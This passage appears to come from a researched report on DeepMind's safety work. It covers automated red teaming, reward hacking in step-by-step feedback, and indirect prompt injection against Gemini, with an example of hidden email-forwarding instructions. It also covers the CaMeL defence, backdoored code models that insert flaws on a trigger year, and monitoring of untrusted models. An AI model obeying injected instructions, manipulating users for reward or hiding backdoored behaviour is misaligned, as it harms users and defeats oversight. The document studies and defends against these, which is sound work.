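- filtering the output, by drawing up to four continuations and returning the first that a second classifier rated as safe, or the least toxic if none passed;
- steering, Dathathri's 2020 method, which adjusts the model's internal numbers towards text that a small classifier rates as less toxic.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of the same prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective API.

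| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that these methods made the model less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay".

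The strictest training filter also made the model predict ordinary text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had reported a similar effect a few months earlier. Classifiers often treat mentions of minority groups as toxic, so a model trained to avoid high toxicity scores also learns to avoid mentioning those groups.

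The usual measure of prediction error can miss such damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter never raises the error per token by more than −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text and ε is the smallest chance that the filter lets a text through. Suppose a filter accepts only one in four texts that mention actresses but accepts all other texts. This grossly unfair filter would raise the error on a 100-token text by at most 1.39/100, or about 0.014 per token, compared with an average of 2.37 for the unfiltered model.

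### Why a specification for language is hard to write

The team's image specifications assumed that a small change to the input should not change the answer. A slightly altered photograph of a sloth still shows a sloth, but replacing "will" with "won't" reverses a sentence's meaning. A specification for language also needs a test of whether the output is acceptable. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), who included all four former verification researchers, explained in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* why such tests are hard to design.

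Toxicity is hard to judge without context. The paper's example is a complaint from a researcher: "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." Few people would call this toxic, but a classifier that sees only the second sentence probably would. What is acceptable also depends on the application, since a news summary may have to report things that a customer-service chatbot should never write. The harm may fall on the reader, the subject of the text, someone the text purports to speak for, or society at large.

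Other harms appear only across many outputs. "He was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that nearly always refers to doctors as men reinforces a stereotype. The specifications in the 2021 verification paper by Berrada and colleagues cover whole distributions of outputs, so they could in principle be used to set a limit on such a pattern. Verification would still require a reliable way to measure the pattern and a fair choice of groups to compare.

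Rauh and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available at the time. All 17 benchmarks they tabulated were for English, and only four tested for outputs that are harmful on their own. Many researchers relied on Perspective API, although its documentation advises against using it for automated moderation.

This is a more basic obstacle than the size of the networks. Even if a verifier could prove that a large model never produces text scoring above 0.5 on Perspective API, the text could still be harmful. Welbl and colleagues had found that the scores become a less reliable guide to harm when they are very low.

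### Red teaming one model with another

Without a specification to prove, researchers could still look for failures. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search at DeepMind. Although they thanked Uesato and Po-Sen Huang for their help, neither was an author, and nor was any other member of the Robust and Verified AI team. (The second author is Saffron Huang.) Two of the authors, Irving and Amelia Glaese, did write other papers with Uesato and Po-Sen Huang. The method has three steps:

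1. Generate questions. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the opening of a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue. They repeated this until they had half a million different questions.
2. Collect answers. A chatbot based on the same model replied to each question.
3. Flag failures. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

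The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Many of the questions were innocent. For example, when asked what superpower it would choose, the chatbot answered invisibility, so that it could spy on people.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 when r = 0.5 and 4.6 when r = 0.99, so it strongly favours the worst replies. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the model kept exploiting one weakness it had found. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, the model wrote questions about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers.

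The automatic search also found things that human testers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the testers' dataset. Some failures had an obvious cause, such as an offensive joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in the training data. With different prompts and detectors, the researchers found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training text, and 3,206 replies out of 100,000 that contained phone numbers. Some of the numbers belonged to real helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave out in the wrong context, and in one reply it gave a hospital's number as its own.

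### From rare failures to a sample

The team's earlier search for failures was more targeted. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The body fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing would probably have missed the problem. The team trained a model to predict dangerous situations using data from earlier, weaker versions of the agents, which failed more often but in related ways. With this model, the median number of attempts needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the body and from 1,000 to 5 for the car.

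They could also work out how often the agent would fail in normal use. Suppose 1% of starting positions are risky, and the agent falls in 1% of attempts from those and never from the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably find no falls. If the testers choose risky positions half the time, they should see about five falls in 1,000 tests. Risky positions are then 50 times as common as in normal use, so the testers count each fall as one fiftieth of a fall. That gives 0.1 falls per 1,000 attempts, or the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

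This calculation requires knowing how often each situation occurs in normal use and whether the agent really failed. A simulator supplies both. Perez and colleagues had neither, because they did not know what users would ask and their classifier made mistakes. Their 3.7% is therefore the rate at which one model flagged answers to another model's questions, and it cannot be converted into the failure rate the public would see.

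Uesato and colleagues had not proved anything about the worst case either, and their predictor could miss a kind of failure that the weaker agents never showed. But they searched a well-defined set of situations for the most dangerous ones, which gives much stronger assurance about rare failures than a sample of questions does. If half a million questions had produced no offensive reply, the true rate could still be as high as six in a million, at 95% confidence. A chatbot that answers 100 million similar questions a day could then give 600 offensive replies. An attacker would also ask different kinds of questions. As Perez and colleagues pointed out, an attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to prevent them all.

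### Sparrow's written rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow came closer to the team's original idea of a specification. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided the aim of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on claiming to have feelings. Uesato, Huang and Dathathri were co-authors.

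The researchers showed each tester one rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it, then to judge whether it had. They used these judgements to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. To measure helpfulness, they had other testers choose the best of several replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Sparrow for replies that people would prefer and that the rule model rated unlikely to break a rule. The researchers repeated this process, with new testers attacking each improved version.

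Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which testers tried to make it do so, less often than the versions without this training. The rate in ordinary use was probably lower, but a determined attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 81%.

Sparrow combined written rules, a deliberate search for violations and training to avoid them. It also learned part of its specification from feedback, as Kohli and colleagues had proposed in 2019. This specification was soft, because people sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and the rule model could only imitate their judgements. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the list of rules was not meant to be complete and needed substantial expansion before real-world use. They also found that training on the rules could worsen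 biases that show up only across many conversations, so checking a single conversation against a rule cannot reveal them.

### Rewarding the answer or the method

A similar question arises when a model has to show its reasoning. Outcome-based feedback rewards a correct final answer, whatever the steps. Process-based feedback rewards each correct step. For example, a model might have to solve this problem: Ana buys 2 packs of 2 pencils and finds 3 more, so how many does she have? Its solution could run:

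- packs and pencils: 2 + 2 = 4;
- adding the ones she found: 4 + 3 = 7.

Seven is correct, but the first step should multiply instead of adding. Outcome-based feedback gives this solution full marks and so teaches the model to add packs to pencils. With 2 packs of 5, the same method would give 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 instead of 13. Process-based feedback marks the first step as wrong.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained a wrong step. One model reached the right total after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

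Some versions also used a reward model to score 96 attempted solutions so that the system could choose the best. The researchers trained the reward model either on whether final answers were correct or on people's judgements of each step.

| Training | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
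| Final answers, plus a reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In the first two rows, the final answers were about equally good, but the model trained only on answers made more reasoning errors. The reasoning error rates are uncertain because people checked only 200 solutions per model and sometimes disagreed. Counting only errors that both checkers found gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting errors that either found gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

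Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggested that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. The model therefore gave a form of process-based feedback without anyone grading the steps. The researchers warned that this might not hold outside maths, because bad reasoning in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, while bad behaviour in other settings can improve the measured result. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, might learn to manipulate its users.

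The main safety argument for process-based feedback was that if people judge each action on its merits, the system gains nothing from changing the conditions under which they will judge it later. MONA, a later Google DeepMind training method, develops this idea. But the judges have to understand every step, which becomes harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

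### What replaced these methods by 2026

Training on human feedback largely replaced the filters of 2021. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study of 38,961 attacks written by people, found that models trained this way were harder to attack the larger they were, while other kinds of model showed no such trend. Research on detoxification continued on a smaller scale. *UniDetox* (2025) reduced toxic output in several models by training them on text generated by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

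Automated red teaming lasted much better. By 2024 "red teaming" covered almost any adversarial test of a model, as in the definition *STAR* (2024) takes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Later researchers also worked on the lack of variety that had produced the questions about invisibility, for example in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the automatic method found replies that a classifier rated toxic, while none of the human participants could. But one of those replies, with a toxicity score of 0.99, was a polite explanation that cats cannot be friends with people, so the problem Welbl and colleagues had found in 2021 remained. Developers now also test for abilities that could cause severe harm.

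Process-based feedback had less success as a training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on whether answers were correct, and that its attempts to use step-by-step reward models had failed. This fits what Uesato and colleagues recommended, which was to use outcome-based feedback where answers can be checked reliably and completely, as they can in much of maths and programming. Leading developers publish little about how they train their best models, so it is unclear how many grade individual steps in 2026. Uesato had moved on to studying whether written reasoning can be trusted, the subject of his 2025 paper with Leike and Kaplan.

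## Proofs about answers and software instead of networks

A computer can check some answers completely, by confirming every step of a mathematical proof or by running a program and measuring what it does. Google DeepMind has used such checks to get guarantees about what its models produce without proving anything about the models themselves.

Suppose a network sorts lists of numbers. The Robust and Verified AI team would have tried to prove that it sorts every list of ten numbers correctly. The alternative is to let the network sort one list, then use a short ordinary program to check that the result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. The check takes a moment and works the same way however large the network is. But it covers only that list, and if the network made a mistake, the user still has no sorted list. The compressed sensing networks that Bunel and colleagues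 verified always give a right answer, but only on small problems.

When no program can check the answer, developers can still limit what the surrounding software does with it. Google DeepMind researchers took this approach to protect AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a computer language for writing proofs. Leo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking software, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, and mathematicians later took it up. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a small example, which takes two lines:

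```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The second line is the proof. It takes a proof of P, called hp, and a proof of Q, called hq, and returns them in the opposite order. If it returned them in the original order, Lean would reject it, because the theorem requires a proof of Q first and hp proves P. A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

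People usually build longer proofs from commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the goal or splits it into parts. AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues built, learned to choose tactics by reinforcement learning:

1. A network with three billion parameters reads the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain.
2. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail, and concentrates on the most promising branches.
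3. Each tactic costs one point, so short proofs score best. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that need three and five more steps, the system counts five, not eight, which encourages it to split goals evenly.
4. The network trains on the steps of every proof that Lean accepts. The researchers discard failed attempts.

Training AlphaProof required far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Some translations were wrong, but the network could still learn from them because they were valid Lean problems. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

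In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct final answers often reached them through wrong steps. Lean rules this out, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A model could cheat by writing "sorry", which Lean lets users put in place of a missing step, so AlphaProof's software rejects tactics that use it. The standard Lean program then checks each finished proof separately, and a further command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

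The researchers tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It proved three of the five problems that were not about geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of computing, during which the system generated hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler cases, and trained on them. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

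The table shows how many problems AlphaProof proved in two larger tests. The last two rows include training on variations.

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row as in the first and proved 25 to 28 percentage points more of the problems. It returned nothing on the rest, which is much safer than returning a wrong proof that looks right.

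A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. For example, Lean's natural numbers do not go below zero, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for natural numbers, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The kernel cannot detect that a mathematician meant something else. Experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. The automatic translator was right on its first try for only 60% of 50 typical Olympiad problems, and for a third of the combinatorics problems among them.

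### AlphaEvolve and automatic scoring

For many tasks there is nothing to prove, but a program can score the results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such tasks. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Language models suggest changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version, then builds on the better ones. To find a large graph with a certain property, for example, the scoring function runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property and returns the graph's size.

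AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open problems in mathematics and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. Anyone can check that method by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, but a good score on such a task shows only that the program did well on the cases it ran.

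Choosing what to score can be the hardest part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not known to include. AlphaEvolve also excludes tasks that need manual experiments, and it would be little use for harmful text, which nobody can score reliably.

### From open problems to Signal's code

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs and uses Lean's error messages to improve its next attempt. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the system solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem,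 but the success rates were only 2.5% and 8.9%.

The researchers later found that the simplest version, a language model and Lean in a loop, could solve the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. They attributed this to better language models and to Lean's feedback. The specialised training behind AlphaProof may therefore matter less as general models improve, while Lean's proof checking remains just as useful.

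Nexus also found errors in how people had translated published statements into Lean, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and another company's system translated the proofs into Lean. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians had already solved some of these problems, including one that had appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

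AI systems can also do good mathematics without Lean. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, but former medallists had to grade them.

Google DeepMind then applied Lean to software. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had proved the core protections of the encryption in Signal, a messaging app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. Like the old team's proofs, these cover every case that the specification allows, but the code contains no neural network.

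The system is called AlphaProof Code. Researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Gemini agents then wrote the proofs. Finally, agents audited the work and marked about 1% of it for people to check. The process took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and both times the system proved the faulty version insecure.

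The proofs concern the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs, because mistakes often arise between a design and its implementation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million show that the instructions carry it out. (Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives a lower total, over three million.)

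Lean checks most of those lines, so nobody has to read them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor works, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic functions are sound, and they don't cover the rest of the app. They don't rule out threats that the experts left out of the specification.

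The researchers found no new flaws in the code they analysed. The four weeks may make the method look faster than it is, because Signal had already verified parts of its own code, which sped up the project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Google has not said what the work cost. Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reported.

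### Instructions hidden in data

Signal's code does the same thing every time, but an AI agent's actions depend partly on what it reads, and anyone can send its user an email. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask Gemini to summarise new messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's private emails to a stranger. The model receives the request and the messages together as text and does not always distinguish instructions it should follow from data it should only read.

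Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, treated this as a form of the adversarial-example problem. The attacker wants one piece of text a that maximises

the average, over requests u and private data d, of success(M(u, d, a)),

where M is the model, and success is 1 if its output calls a tool that sends d to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The altered sloth photograph had to fool a classifier once. This text has to work on many users whose private data the attacker has never seen, so the researchers optimised it on invented conversations and tested it on 500 others.

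They used three automatic attacks. TAP and Actor Critic generate ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random tokens. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one attack succeeded on over 70% of the test cases in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

For Gemini 2.5 the researchers used adversarial training, as Kohli's team had done with image classifiers. They generated many thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the hidden instructions, and trained the model on these pairs. They included the email tool in training but kept the calendar tool for testing. The table shows how often each attack obtained a passport number.

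| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, with no noticeable loss of general ability, but the best attack on the unfamiliar tool still nearly always worked. When the researchers reused attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. This weaker test made the new model look much safer than it was. Kohli and colleagues had described the same problem in tests of image classifiers in 2019.

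A warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success with the calendar to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues thought such defences were probably too closely fitted to their simple tests, and a user may sometimes want the agent to share private data. They concluded that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can list every attack, and recommended combining it with protections outside the model.

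### CaMeL

One such protection is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and nine colleagues, including Shi, published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to give the agent two language models with different powers. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains the design. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot use tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan.

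Suppose a user asks the agent to send a guest list to a caterer, whose address is in a quote the caterer sent. The plan might be:

```
quote   = read_file("caterer quote")
address = ask_quarantined_model("caterer's email address", quote)
guests  = read_file("guest list")
send_email(to=address, body=guests)
```

If someone has hidden "delete all files" in the quote, nothing happens, because the plan contains no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. But an attacker could still put a false address in the quote and have the guest list sent to a stranger. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the action. Here the rule might block it, because the address came from an untrusted file and the address's owner is not permitted to read the guest list.

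Interval bound propagation is used to find narrow limits on a network's output. CaMeL instead assumes that the quarantined model might return anything, and relies on rules to prevent the forbidden action. Its guarantee therefore holds for any text an attacker writes and a model of any size, provided that the rules, labels and interpreter are correct.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a carefully designed system may stay secure even if its model is vulnerable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences but completed somewhat fewer tasks.

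It has other drawbacks. The rule in the example would refuse the caterer's real address too, so the user would have to step in. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents that plan first are less interactive and that their rules must be specified carefully. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings. The plans also use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from the full language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. A simpler language designed for security would help.

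*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL with agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper did not build the whole system and warns against extending the result to every version of CaMeL, but it shows that borrowing the principle is not enough. A shell command can do many different things, which probably makes it harder to write a rule that blocks only the harmful uses.

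Even a perfect version of CaMeL would allow many failures. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker can still make the summary false, because CaMeL controls actions but doesn't check whether a value is true. The privileged model can also make a bad plan without any attacker. For example, if a user asks it to tidy up old invitations, it might delete the wrong folder without breaking any rule.

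### Who did this work

The table counts the seven members of the Robust and Verified AI team and the eight regular co-authors.

| Work | Members of the team | Regular co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 39 authors | Kohli | None |
| AlphaEvolve, 18 authors | Kohli, Huang | Kumar |
| AlphaProof Code announcement, 2 authors | Kohli | None |
| Report on defending Gemini, 14 authors | None | None |
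| CaMeL, 10 authors | None | None |

Kohli is the only member of the old team linked to both its verification work and the new proofs in Lean. (The Huang among AlphaProof's authors is Aja Huang, not Po-Sen Huang.) Po-Sen Huang and Kumar worked on scoring programs, and their names on the AlphaEvolve paper show that both were still at Google DeepMind in May 2025. HeadTopics' *Google DeepMind、Signalプロトコルの機械コードを数か月で形式的検証済み* names eight people who worked on the Signal project, none of them from the old team, but the list is incomplete.

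The security work has a less visible connection through Dvijotham. Shi and colleagues thank him for his part in "initial project leadership and development", and Carlini, Tramèr and Hayes, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, had written papers with him before. He had probably left for ServiceNow by the time the two papers came out.

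## Alignment and interpretability at Google DeepMind

CaMeL leaves the model unchanged and limits the harm it can do. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team works on training models to pursue what people intend. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

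### From the sister team to the present group

Before 2024, DeepMind had an Alignment team and a Scalable Alignment team. Geoffrey Irving led the Scalable Alignment team, which covered long-term safety and language model safety, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He had earlier led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, as he mentions in *Why I joined AISI*, and co-led a Google Brain project on neural networks that prove theorems. Irving was also the clearest personal link between alignment research and Kohli's old team, because he co-wrote papers with Uesato and Huang in 2022.

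He left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and started there in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he spent part of the time between jobs "formalising interval arithmetic", the kind of calculation behind interval bound propagation. He became the institute's chief scientist, and after about two years there he announced that he would leave to found an alignment research nonprofit.

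By August 2024 the two DeepMind teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment team. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes two subteams, AGI Alignment, whose work included interpretability and oversight, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the overall team, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the larger organisation around it, which included a group that trained the then-current Gemini models to be safe.

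The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Asked by a reader about its size, one of the authors replied that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted. The two increases together come to about 90%, so the team probably had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. The count left out people working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness, so it would not have included a former member of Kohli's team who still worked on robustness.

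The July 2026 update describes work on monitoring, Gemini's training, interpretability, oversight, alignment tests, dangerous capabilities and the theory of agents. It gives no headcount. By then, Frontier Safety had spread to many teams across Google. *Google Deepmind*, a page in an outside survey, also lists an engineering group for automating alignment research.

### The 2025 plan

The team's fullest statement of its strategy is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). It sets out a plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. None of its 30 authors was a member of the Robust and Verified AI team or one of that team's eight regular co-authors.

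The plan relies on five assumptions:

1. Developers will keep building AI in roughly the present way, by training large networks on data.
2. Nothing fundamental stops such systems at human ability, so people will eventually need AI to help them supervise AI.
3. Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. Safety methods must therefore be ready for use at short notice.
4. AI may speed up AI research, which leads to still faster progress and leaves little time to react.
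5. Capabilities will not jump by large amounts when computing power and research effort increase gradually. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

Much depends on the fifth assumption, which limits how much capabilities change for each increase in computing or research effort, but not how fast those increases happen. If AI speeds up research, as the fourth assumption allows, several generations of AI systems could pass in the time that people now need to study one.

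Shah and colleagues distinguished four sources of severe harm. In misuse, a user deliberately tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Mistakes cause harm that the system did not foresee, and structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment, because Shah and colleagues expected ordinary testing and safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Many of the failures that Kohli's team had studied, such as navigation agents getting lost in easy mazes, would count as mistakes.

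The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, by improving how people judge its behaviour and then training it in a wider range of situations. In the second, developers assume that this training has failed and treat the model like an employee they don't trust, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

### What the plan kept from robustness research

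Kohli's team had used adversarial training on image classifiers. Shah and colleagues recommended it to prevent rare but disastrous failures, but they doubted that it would produce a reliable model, because it might only fix the failures that are easiest to find.

They gave an example of a failure that no search would find. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. A model could behave perfectly unless its input contains the two prime factors of a particular number. Testers could not find those factors, so the model would pass every test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already trained models to insert security flaws into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models still did so after standard safety training.

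One remedy is to alter the model's internal values directly, rather than search for the input, so that the model behaves as if it had seen the correct primes. Developers can then train it to behave well in that state. Similarly, the bounds that verification researchers compute on a network's internal values include values that no real input produces. The risk is that the altered state may represent something else, such as a belief that the developer wants the bad action.

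Like Kohli and colleagues in 2019, the paper warns against trusting tests that use weak attacks, and it gives an example from research on image classifiers. Many papers at a 2018 conference proposed defences that relied on making attacks harder to compute. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had fully broken six of the seven defences they examined and partly broken the other.

Shah and colleagues said less about formal proof. They wrote that proving a system will never do something, whatever its input, would be a stronger argument for safety than any they could offer. Such proofs were feasible only for small networks, though proofs about parts of a larger system might be attainable. They listed formal methods among the long-term bets worth funding but left them out of the main plan, because they doubted that methods with stronger guarantees would be ready in time. They did include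 proofs in the second line of defence, where they could show that the software confining a model has no bugs.

### Amplified oversight and debate

Training on human feedback fails when people can't tell which answer is better. Amplified oversight uses AI to uncover a system's reasons for its answer, and aims to let a human judge that answer as well as if they understood all of those reasons. For example, a lawyer may need weeks to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to one faulty clause, the lawyer can check that clause in minutes.

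The second AI may be wrong or dishonest too, so Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors. If a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of those on two more, and so on for ten levels, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at the bottom. At each level the debaters choose the branch they disagree about, so the judge has to settle only one of the 1,024. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly solve problems that would take far too long to work through.

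Real debaters may not know where the flaw in an argument is, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 technical claims, and neither side knows which one is wrong. The honest debater has to challenge one claim and will miss the flaw 99 times out of 100. In a newer version called prover-estimator debate, the honest debater instead gives a probability for each claim. If each is 99% and the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the argument is weak. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is too low, but cannot, because they don't know where the flaw is either.

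The experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. Many use questions about a text the judge cannot read, and the debaters supply short quotations from it that the judge can trust. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate such questions against copies of themselves, rewarding the arguments that a judge model preferred. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%, which Shah and colleagues called modest.

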